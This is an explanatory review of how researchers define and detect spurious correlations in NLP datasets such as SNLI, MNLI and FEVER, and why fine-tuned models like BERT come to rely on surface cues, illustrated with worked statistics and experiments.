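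In the model, the correlation is equally strong at every dataset size, and larger datasets only provide more evidence for it. Ravuru and Srivastava, however, summarise this work as showing that spurious correlations become more pronounced as datasets grow.

### Three ways to rank cue words

Before this test, researchers mostly looked for cue words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

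PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ] = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

If the labels are equally common, p(label) is the same for every word, so PMI ranks words only by the share of their occurrences that come with the label. It takes no account of how many occurrences there are. Two invented words in a dataset with three equally common labels show the difference:

| | Common word | Rare word |
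|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 1,000 | 12 |
| Occurrences with the label "contradiction" | 450 (45%) | 9 (75%) |
| z-statistic | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| PMI, in nats (natural-logarithm units) | 0.30 | 0.81 |

For the common word, the standard deviation is √(⅓ × ⅔ / 1,000) = 0.0149, so z = (0.45 − 0.333)/0.0149 = 7.8, and PMI is ln(0.45/0.333) = 0.30. For the rare word, the standard deviation is 0.136, so z = (0.75 − 0.333)/0.136 = 3.1, and PMI is ln(0.75/0.333) = 0.81. The rare word therefore ranks first by PMI but second by z.

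Whether a z of 3.1 is enough depends on how many words the auditor tests. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and Gardner and colleagues wanted at most a 1% chance of any false alarm among them, so they divided 0.01 by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction). This puts the cutoff at a z of about 4.96, which only the common word exceeds. A word with 12 occurrences would fall short even if all 12 were in contradictions, since its z would be 4.9.

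This caution is reasonable because an uninformative word that occurs 12 times has about one chance in 260 of coming with "contradiction" at least nine times. If all 28,000 words occurred 12 times each, about 108 would do so by luck. But a word with 100,000 occurrences would exceed the cutoff if only 34.1% of them came with "contradiction", compared with the expected 33.3%. The z-statistic measures how sure one can be that a link exists, so a link can exceed the cutoff and still be too weak to matter. The statistic also assumes that occurrences are independent, which is doubtful when one worker writes many hypotheses with the same favourite phrase.

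Researchers who use PMI can keep rare words out of their lists. Gururangan and colleagues, for example, added 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI. If this means 100 for each pairing of a word with a label, the common word's PMI falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and the rare word's from 0.81 to 0.05, which reverses their order. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, though, and Gardner and colleagues consider it an advantage that their test needs no such setting.

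Local mutual information (LMI) is another compromise. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used it on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, because the plain share p(label | word) favours rare phrases. It multiplies PMI by the frequency with which the word and the label occur together:

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

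Within a single dataset, LMI ranks words by their count with the label times PMI. The common word gets 450 × 0.30 = 135 and the rare word 9 × 0.81 = 7.3. In FEVER's training data, "did not" has the highest LMI for refuted claims, and 83% of its occurrences are in such claims. "To be" comes eighth with only 50%, ahead of "unable to" with 88%, because it is much more common. LMI helps find the cues that affect the most examples, but it has no built-in cutoff for ruling out links that could be due to chance.

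The words most strongly linked to each label in SNLI depend considerably on the measure. Gururangan and colleagues' PMI lists include "outdoors" and "nobody". The strongest words by z are "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment. "To" fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to neutral hypotheses.

Gardner and colleagues also looked for signs that models learn these everyday cues. They gave single words to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They point out that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the words differently in a sentence. The high-z groups probably also contain strong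 cues such as "sleeping", so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of weak cues.

None of these measures can show why a word and a label go together. Gardner and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their test to a grammar task, deciding whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. In "have a box of chocolates", "of chocolates" belongs to the noun "box". The combination of "have" and "of" predicts this answer very strongly, but they do not count it as an artefact, because English almost never allows the alternative. So even they use knowledge of the language, as well as statistics, to decide what is spurious.

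### Features a reader needs

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that the term "spurious" covers two kinds of feature. Some are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. Others affect the label in a way that depends on the context, so a model needs them to do the task.

To separate the two, they borrow a pair of probabilities from the theory of causation. Both concern the correct label of a text and what would happen to it if somebody changed the text:

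- The **probability of necessity** (PN) starts from a text that has the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The **probability of sufficiency** (PS) starts from a text that has neither the feature nor the label. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

In symbols, let Y(X = x) be the label that the text would have if feature X were set to x. Then

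PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Joshi and colleagues characterise a feature by averaging the values for individual texts over all contexts. They define its spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency.

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of being either necessary or sufficient for the review's label. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive if another director's name replaces Spielberg's, and adding Spielberg's name to a bad review does not make it good. The name can still correlate with praise, for instance if the people who collected the reviews chose famous directors' best-loved films, but an ideal reader would ignore it when labelling the review.

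The word "not", by contrast, can be necessary for determining the label. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which is a contradiction. Someone who could not see whether the hypothesis contained "not" would be unable to label it, so the probability of necessity (PN) is high. But "not" is unnecessary if the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", because her anger already contradicts the premise.

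Joshi and colleagues class the PS of "not" as low, and it is certainly well below one. With the premise "A dog runs through a field", adding "not" to the hypothesis "The dog is moving" turns an entailment into a contradiction, but adding it to "The dog is brown" leaves the pair neutral. If entailments and neutral pairs were equally common and "not" always negated the main verb, PS would be about one half. That is much higher than for a director's name, but too low for a model to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not".

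Word overlap is similar. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and the two sentences share most of their words. Replacing one of the shared words usually destroys the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor", though some replacements preserve it, as in "An actor paid the doctor". PN is therefore high. But overlap is not sufficient for entailment. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", although every word of the hypothesis is in the premise.

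| Feature and label | Necessity | Sufficiency | What an ideal reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name, positive review | Near zero | Near zero | Ignores it |
| "Not", contradiction | High | Limited | Uses it together with the rest of the text |
| Word overlap, entailment | High | Limited | Uses it together with word order and meaning |

Joshi and colleagues also estimated the probability of necessity (PN) on a small sample. They removed a feature from 20 random examples, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. With 20 examples, an estimate of 0.8 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.56 to 0.94, so the true PN could be higher for overlap than for negation. Both estimates are too far above the one for punctuation for the difference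 to be chance.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe word overlap and negation as logically independent of the inference relation. That is right if it means only that neither one determines the relation by itself. But changing them can change the relation, as it did in most of Joshi and colleagues' examples.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that relying on a single feature is not always bad. A model's prediction should depend on the word "not", for example. The dependence becomes a fault when the model ignores the rest of the text. This can happen because the training data link "not" too closely to one label, or because the model never learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation. Only the first cause is a dataset artefact, in the sense of an accident of how the data were collected.

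Joshi and colleagues' formal definition is closer to Gardner and colleagues' than this disagreement suggests. It counts any feature with a probability of sufficiency (PS) below one as spurious, and they admit that this could include every feature in language, since context can modify almost anything. The practical difference is that they also consider whether a feature is necessary for the label, which determines what a model should do with a spurious feature.

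### Correlation without influence, and influence without correlation

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares two properties. A word is uninformative if it does not predict the label by itself, as Gardner and colleagues require. The label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label. Eisenstein uses artificial reviews to show that neither property implies the other. Each review has a subject ("the pizza"), a verb that may be negated ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious").

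In Eisenstein's grammar, a review's sentiment depends only on its verb and adjective. Suppose the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. At α = 0.4, 70% of pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" then helps predict the sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. This is a spurious correlation in the classical sense, and it would probably not hold on another website whose users prefer sushi.

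The verb and the adjective can show the reverse. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with these wordings:

| Wording | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| was delicious | 90 | 0 |
| wasn't disappointing | 10 | 0 |
| was disappointing | 0 | 80 |
| wasn't delicious | 0 | 20 |

"Delicious" occurs 110 times, and 90 of these reviews (82%) are positive. "Wasn't" occurs 30 times, and 20 of these reviews (67%) are negative. Both words predict the sentiment, even though all the reviews are worded normally. For both words to be uninformative, all four wordings would have to be equally common, with people writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Even then, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of any sentence, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from the lack of correlation that the adjective did not matter.

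Eisenstein concludes that uninformative words are extremely rare in natural text and that their absence does not mean a dataset is defective. The correlations worth removing are those where a word predicts the label but changing the word cannot change the label. Identifying them requires knowledge of how the task works, because counts of words and labels are not enough. For film reviews, for example, one can reasonably assume that the actors' identities should not affect the sentiment.

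Eisenstein's grammar and Joshi and colleagues' causal model treat the text as the cause of the label, which fits an annotator who reads a review and then judges it. In SNLI, however, workers received a label first and then wrote a hypothesis to match. Eisenstein acknowledges this alternative but leaves it for later work.

The other difficulty is that most researchers are happy for a model to associate "delicious" with praise but unhappy for it to associate "not" with contradiction. Eisenstein points out that neither property supports this distinction, because the verb and the adjective in the artificial reviews are both informative and can both change the sentiment. Anyone who singles out negation therefore needs another reason. Eisenstein suggests that a word like "not" appears in many tasks, and its meaning should not be tied to a label in each of them.

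### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky ask what would happen if dataset makers followed Gardner and colleagues' reasoning. In their example of four phrases, no single word predicts the label, but a model can still get a perfect training score by memorising pairs of words. A model that learned that "very good" is positive would also label "not very good" as positive. It could only guess the label for "good" alone, because none of the pairs it memorised would apply.

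If a word is spurious because context can reverse it, pairs and triples of words must be spurious for the same reason. But Schwartz and Stanovsky use the exclusive-or function to show that balancing pairs can remove everything there is to learn. The function's output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so neither input predicts the output alone, but together they determine it. If every pair of input values had to appear equally often with 0 and 1, the inputs would no longer predict the output. In a dataset whose longest text has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words leaves no information about the labels.

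This shows that "context can reverse it" is too broad a definition of spurious. That is less of a problem for the test based on z, because Gardner and colleagues apply the test to single words and admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable even if it were possible, because readers need defaults. If asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, a sensible reader would answer Joe Biden, even though the answer would be Donald Trump for 2019 and Josiah Bartlet for the first season of *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a model should be able to assume this unless the text suggests otherwise. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they don't want models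 to use as defaults.

How much of a real correlation reflects useful knowledge of the world has to be measured separately for each dataset. Schuster and colleagues tested this on FEVER with a network given only the claims. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors, which carry some world knowledge, and 54.1% with random vectors. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%, so most of the network's advantage seems to come from the wording of FEVER's claims. World knowledge can also go out of date. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title was true until she won one in July 2019.

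### Sentiment words

These definitions differ most clearly on words such as "amazing" and "delicious". Gardner and colleagues count the link between these words and praise as spurious, because a test of understanding should not reward anyone for knowing it. The link is hardly spurious by Joshi and colleagues' measures. Their example of a sufficient feature is the sentence "the movie is brilliant", which tends to make a review positive wherever someone adds it. Eisenstein treats the link as causal and stable, since one can imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza but hardly one for whom "amazing" is a negative word.

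A word whose link with a label is legitimate can still cause errors. Schwartz and Stanovsky give "amazing" as an example of such a word, and they illustrate the problem with the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer enjoyed the film. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods of attributing the prediction to individual words all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that one sentence does not show how common the problem is, and their model dates from before 2022.

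Ravuru and Srivastava take a similar view of sentiment words, writing that they correlate with the label "because they are what the task measures". In a causal check that removed the words but kept the sentiment, they found no undue reliance on them. This judgement is sensible, but it required an understanding of the task and does not follow from their statistical definition, under which "amazing" is as much an artefact as "cat".

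On balance, the evidence suggests that the link between "amazing" and praise is valid information that a model can misuse. Dataset makers have little reason to remove it from training data, but a test of understanding should include enough sarcasm, negation and ambiguity to show whether the model uses anything besides this link.

### What an auditor should count as a fault

An auditor has to judge the data and the model separately. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws this line by placing spurious correlations in the data and using "shortcut" only for a model that bases its decisions on one. It also separates correlations that already exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds in photographs, from those that only the collection of the data introduced, such as a photographer's signature on the pictures of one kind of bird. The competing definitions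 lead to different lists of faults:

| Definition | Fault in the data | Fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Competency (Gardner and colleagues) | Any word that predicts the label by itself, including "amazing" | It favours a label because of one word |
| Necessity and sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | A link stronger than the feature's real effect on the label | It reacts to an irrelevant feature, or treats a necessary one as sufficient |
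| Informativeness with invariance (Eisenstein) | A word that predicts the label although changing it cannot change the label | Its prediction changes with such a word |
| Genuine defaults (Schwartz and Stanovsky) | A link with no basis outside the dataset, or a social stereotype | It keeps to a default that the context overrules |

The definitions also call for different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should reverse the label. An invariance test suits a director's name. If replacing "Spielberg" changes the predicted sentiment, that is a fault under every definition in the table.

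The same deletion test would be a mistake for "not". A model should change its answer from "contradiction" to "entailment" when "not" is deleted from "The dog is not moving". For a necessary feature, the auditor needs examples that keep the feature but have a different label, such as the entailment "The dog is not asleep" for the dog in the field. A model that answers "contradiction" there is treating "not" as sufficient for that label.

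Researchers seldom state which definition they are using. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and found that only 4% relied on a formal causal definition. The others used practical criteria, often more than one: 44% considered whether a correlation holds on new data, 36% whether it is relevant to the task, 28% whether it causes harm and 18% whether a person would use it.

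These grounds can conflict. Whether a correlation holds on new data depends on which data the auditor has in mind, since almost any correlation would fail on some imaginable dataset. Bell and Wang regard the link between the names of minority groups and abuse as a stable fact about online comments, so a model that uses it may stay accurate on next year's comments. But the model will also rate harmless comments that name those groups as more abusive, and an auditor concerned with harm has to count that as a fault even if the correlation holds.

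## Why fine-tuned models come to rely on surface features

A fine-tuned model can rely on a surface cue even when it also represents the feature that the task is about. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) starts from two findings about BERT that seem to conflict. A classifier trained on BERT's vectors can recover who did what to whom in a sentence more than 90% of the time. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words.

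A model could learn from MNLI's training data that word overlap does not guarantee entailment. About 90% of the examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise are entailments, but the other 10% are counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues proposed that two things determine which feature a model uses: how easily each feature can be extracted from the model's pre-trained vectors, which they call extractability, and how many training examples contain the surface cue without the label it usually predicts.

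### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to a yes-or-no task with one target feature t, which always determines the label, and one spurious feature s, which usually accompanies it. In the invented dataset about the dog in the field, t is the property that the hypothesis cannot be true of the scene, and s is the word "not". Every example belongs to one of four groups:

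| Group | Hypothesis for "A dog runs through a field" | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The dog is not moving. | Yes |
| Neither | An animal is outdoors. | No |
| s-only | The dog is not asleep. | No |
| t-only | The dog is asleep. | Yes |

All ten examples in the invented dataset are "both" or "neither", so the meaning rule and the "not" rule fit them equally well. An s-only example, which has the cue but not the meaning, is evidence against the "not" rule. Lovering and colleagues call the share of these examples in the training data the s-only rate. Adding "The dog is not asleep" to the ten examples gives a rate of 1/11, or about 9%. After training, the model's error on new s-only examples shows how much it relies on the cue.

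They measured extractability with minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed as a way to capture the effort needed to read a feature as well as the accuracy of the reading. Imagine sending the feature's labels to someone who already has the texts. The sender divides the examples into blocks and, before each new block, trains a classifier on the blocks already sent. The better the classifier predicts the new labels, the fewer bits they cost. For a feature that is either present or absent,

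MDL = |B₁| + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

where |B₁| is the size of the first block, which costs one bit per label because no classifier exists yet. The sum runs over all later examples, and p comes from the classifier trained on the preceding blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, and one feature is easy to read while another is hard:

| Sentences | Easy feature: average p | Bits | Hard feature: average p | Bits |
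|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 8.7 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 113 | | 347 |

The calculation uses the same p for every sentence in a block. Both classifiers end up accurate, so comparing their final accuracy would miss most of the difference. If the easy feature is the cue and the hard one is the target, the relative extractability of the target is MDL(s)/MDL(t) = 113/347 = 0.33. A value above 1 would mean the target is easier to extract than the cue.

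Lovering and colleagues first tested their idea on a small network without pre-training. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was always the presence of the number 2. They trained it on 200,000 sequences for each of four target features.

| Target feature | MDL of the cue (thousand bits) | MDL of the target (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
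| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 176 |
| Some two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 398 |

Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits. Two of the targets took more than this because the classifiers overfitted the early blocks and then assigned high probability to wrong labels.

When the target was the presence of a 1, 200 training sequences (0.1%) that contained the cue but not the target were enough for the network to stop using the cue. It kept making errors when the target was that the first and last numbers are equal, even after a large share of the sequences contradicted the cue.

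For the experiments with pre-trained models, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one of them, the target is whether the verb agrees with its subject. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, but it would be ungrammatical with "wounds". The cue is that the noun just before the verb ("lawyer") is singular. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest s-only rate at which a model's score was nearly perfect.

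The easier the target was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer s-only examples the models needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Where the target was easier to extract than the cue, the models used the target even if the training data contained no s-only examples.

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. Their measure is also partly circular. To find the MDL of the target, they trained the whole model to tell s-only examples from "both" examples, which is the same distinction it has to learn in fine-tuning. It is not surprising that a distinction that takes many examples to learn on its own also takes many to learn alongside a cue. But this objection doesn't apply to the MDL of the cue, which by itself had a correlation of −0.71 with the evidence that BERT needed.

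Other researchers have since used the measure to look for shortcuts elsewhere. *MultiContrievers* (2024) applies it to models that search for documents. It also cites earlier work in which the extractability of gender predicted gender bias in two other tasks.

### Learning to use linguistic features

If extractability after pre-training matters, the amount of pre-training should matter too. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by fine-tuning models on data that fit two rules equally well. One rule used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Simplified versions of their sentences look like this:

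| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | Cats who are eating mice purr. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr. | No | Yes | 0 |

The linguistic rule and the surface rule give opposite labels on the test sentences. Warstadt and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule and −1 for one that always follows the surface rule. If a model gives both labels equally often, its score is twice its accuracy minus one, so a model that follows the linguistic rule on 75% of the sentences scores 0.5.

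Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The researchers pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion. They trained each model on every task with 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data replaced by sentences that fit only the linguistic rule. As a control, they also trained each model on each of the nine features separately. With three learning rates, this came to 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs for each of the 13 models, or 3,471 in all.

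Nearly all the models passed the controls. Only those pre-trained on less than 100 million words failed, and only on two of the linguistic features. Most models could therefore learn either rule when it was the only one available. When both rules fitted the training data, all the models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa consistently tended towards the linguistic rule, but it still often followed the surface one.

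| Words of pre-training | Share of separating examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No complete change by 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way at 0% |

So the models learned to represent linguistic features long before they learned to use them when a surface feature would also work. The experiment shows only that this second step came somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. It included just one model at the upper end, whose pre-training text contained news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books that the others had. The number of separating examples needed fell steadily as pre-training text increased from 1 million words, which is better evidence for the effect of quantity.

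### Predictivity and availability

In Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous data, both rules always gave the correct label, but cues in real data usually have exceptions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed that training may not favour the more reliable feature. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it.

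They could set both, because they generated the data themselves. Each example had a label y of −1 or +1, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. The predictivity of feature i was the probability that its sign matched the label:

ρ_i = P(y = sign(z_i))

A random mapping then turned both features into an input of 100 numbers. Multiplying the shortcut's contribution by a larger factor than the core feature's made the shortcut more available.

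Some use of a less reliable feature can be sensible, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the best possible classifier. In one setting, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. The best classifier then gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and is 90.7% accurate, which is hardly better than using the core feature alone. Any heavier use of the shortcut counts as shortcut bias.

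When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the more available feature even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with more layers. Similarly, an image classifier relied too heavily on a larger shape when a smaller one was a more reliable guide to the label.

The cross-entropy loss helps to explain why availability matters. Its gradient with respect to the score of the correct label is −(1 − p), so an example pulls hard on the weights while p is low and hardly at all once p is near one. Suppose that a cue and the intended feature always agree, but the cue is three times as strong in the input:

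score = w_s × 3z + w_c × z

Starting from weights of zero, one step of training makes w_s three times as large as w_c. The cue then contributes nine times as much to the score as the other feature, because its weight and its input are both three times as large. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the pull of each example on the weights falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so w_c grows very slowly. Hermann and colleagues cite a similar theoretical account, in which a network reduces the loss using some of the predictive features and leaves others unused.

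The features never disagree in this example, but they sometimes did in Hermann and colleagues' data. Networks without nonlinear units came close to the best classifier on that data, and the bias toward more available features appeared once the researchers added a single layer of nonlinear units. They also proved, using several approximations, that among very wide two-layer networks, availability affects one common nonlinear type but not the linear type. BERT and its successors are deep and nonlinear, but none of these experiments used language, so the results apply to those models only by analogy.

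### Where simplicity is measured and where it is assumed

Researchers often explain fine-tuned models' reliance on surface features by saying that neural networks tend to learn simple functions over complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias, and that surface cues are simple. But whether a cue is simple for a given model needs to be tested, and not all of these researchers have tested it.

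*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) argues that a model's rapid early progress must come mostly from biases, because researchers commonly describe biases as simple surface patterns. The cue in the paper's experiment was a digit placed in front of the hypothesis. Because this cue was designed to be simple, it can't show how simple the cues in SNLI are. Many of those are long lists of unrelated words, such as "nobody", "sleeping" and "outdoors". Each word is easy to detect, but a model has to learn the whole list.

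A feature that looks simple to people may not be one that a model readily uses. Sentence length seems simple, and it is a cue in SNLI, but most of Warstadt and colleagues' models made little use of it. They generally followed the linguistic rule, even when no training examples distinguished it from the length rule. The same models strongly favoured a rule based on whether the sentence was in title case (The Cat Chased a Mouse). This may be because nearly every word of a title-case sentence shows the pattern, which would make it highly available in Hermann and colleagues' sense, whereas RoBERTa has to infer length from the positions of word pieces. Warstadt and colleagues did not test this explanation.

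Models do not always readily use features that look simple to people. The claim that models favour simple features is well supported where researchers measured how easily a model could extract a feature, as Lovering and colleagues did, or controlled this, as Hermann and colleagues did. Where researchers only judged a feature to be simple by looking at it, the claim adds little to the observation that the model used it.

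### Which features models learn first

Utama and colleagues tracked BERT's reliance on a cue during training by putting a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. In a proportion m of these, the digit matched the correct label (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral), and in the rest it was misleading. They fine-tuned BERT with m at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and tested it at intervals on two versions of the same test pairs. The digit was always right in the biased version and always wrong in the anti-biased version.

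Within the first 10,000 training steps, accuracy rose to 100% on the biased version and fell to almost 0% on the anti-biased one. Since the pairs differed only in the digit, BERT must have been relying on it almost exclusively. The effect was strongest at m = 0.9, but it appeared in all four settings, including the one where the digit was wrong 40% of the time. That digit is much less accurate than a fully trained BERT, which gets about 84% of MNLI right, but a model that has only just begun to learn the task has no better way to predict the label. Some methods for reducing reliance on cues use models at this early stage to find examples that can be answered from a cue alone.

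Models fine-tuned on very few examples may rely on words unrelated to the task. In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on nine film reviews, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. They then estimated how much each word contributed to its predictions. The words most typical of negative predictions were common ones unrelated to sentiment. Words such as "good" and "bad" became prominent only with about ten times as many reviews, when accuracy reached 85%.

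Chen and colleagues ranked the words by local mutual information (LMI), which favours common words. This probably explains part of why common words ranked high early on. It can't explain why "good" and "bad" moved up later, because the researchers used the same measure throughout.

Models learn examples that contradict a cue late in fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four. They tracked pairs that contradict the overlap cue, in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Accuracy on all held-out pairs stopped improving around epoch 5, but accuracy on the held-out pairs that contradict the cue kept rising until around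 epoch 10. Training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

Exceptions to a surface pattern are too few to change ordinary validation accuracy much, so a developer who stops training when that accuracy levels off will stop while the model is still learning them.

### Why a few counterexamples matter

Only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs (about 0.2%) are non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Even such a small group can affect what a model learns.

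Suppose 1,000 training examples contain a cue, and 990 of them have the label it points to. A model that uses only the cue must give all 1,000 the same probability p for that label. The loss is lowest at p = 0.99, where the gradients on the model's score balance: the 990 ordinary examples contribute 0.01 each and the 10 counterexamples contribute 0.99 each in the opposite direction, so each group totals 9.9. The average loss is then 0.056, and the model can reduce it further only by using something that distinguishes the 10 counterexamples from the other 990. Without the counterexamples, the cue alone could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, leaving almost nothing for the intended feature to improve.

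Tu and colleagues tested the importance of counterexamples by removing them from MNLI's training data. They ranked the neutral and contradictory pairs by word overlap, removed progressively more of them starting with the highest overlap, and evaluated the fine-tuned models on HANS, where every hypothesis reuses words from the premise. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models performed close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

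The deletions covered 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, far more than just the 727 with complete overlap. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably also teach a model that overlap does not guarantee entailment.

Counterexamples do not help every model. Tu and colleagues also trained a BERT model from scratch on the full dataset, including the same 727 counterexamples, and it did no better than chance on HANS. A network can memorise a few hundred exceptions, but that does not help it with new sentences. To generalise from them, it needs a feature that separates the exceptions from the rest, and pre-training seems to supply one.

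The number of counterexamples needed also depends on how hard that feature is to learn. Quora Question Pairs, a paraphrase recognition dataset, has 247 pairs of questions with exactly the same words but different meanings. The PAWS test set consists of such pairs, for example "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pre-training helped much less on PAWS than on HANS.

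To find out why, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set. All of them soon reached 100% on HANS, but they struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and more complex in structure. This matches Lovering and colleagues' finding that a model needs more evidence when the target is harder to extract.

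Counterexamples also matter in the training of chat models. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a family of open models whose fine-tuning data is all public. About 250 of the training prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training responses reject the premise. The resulting model also rejected true premises in questions with the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

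Murray and colleagues then trained models on different numbers of these rejections and of similar questions with true premises and proper answers. Models trained on fewer rejections, or on more true premises, rejected fewer true facts. All of them still rejected over 90% of the false premises. Because Murray and colleagues changed the training data themselves, these results are evidence that the data caused the behaviour, rather than just being correlated with it.

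### Whether more pre-training solves the problem

More pre-training can make a fine-tuned model less reliant on surface features, but results from Tu and colleagues in 2020 suggest that it makes little difference unless the fine-tuning data contains enough counterexamples for the feature in question. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% for the smaller BERT to 77.1% for the larger RoBERTa. On PAWS, the same models scored between 36% and 43%, with no clear benefit from either size or data, and a BERT without pre-training scored 41%.

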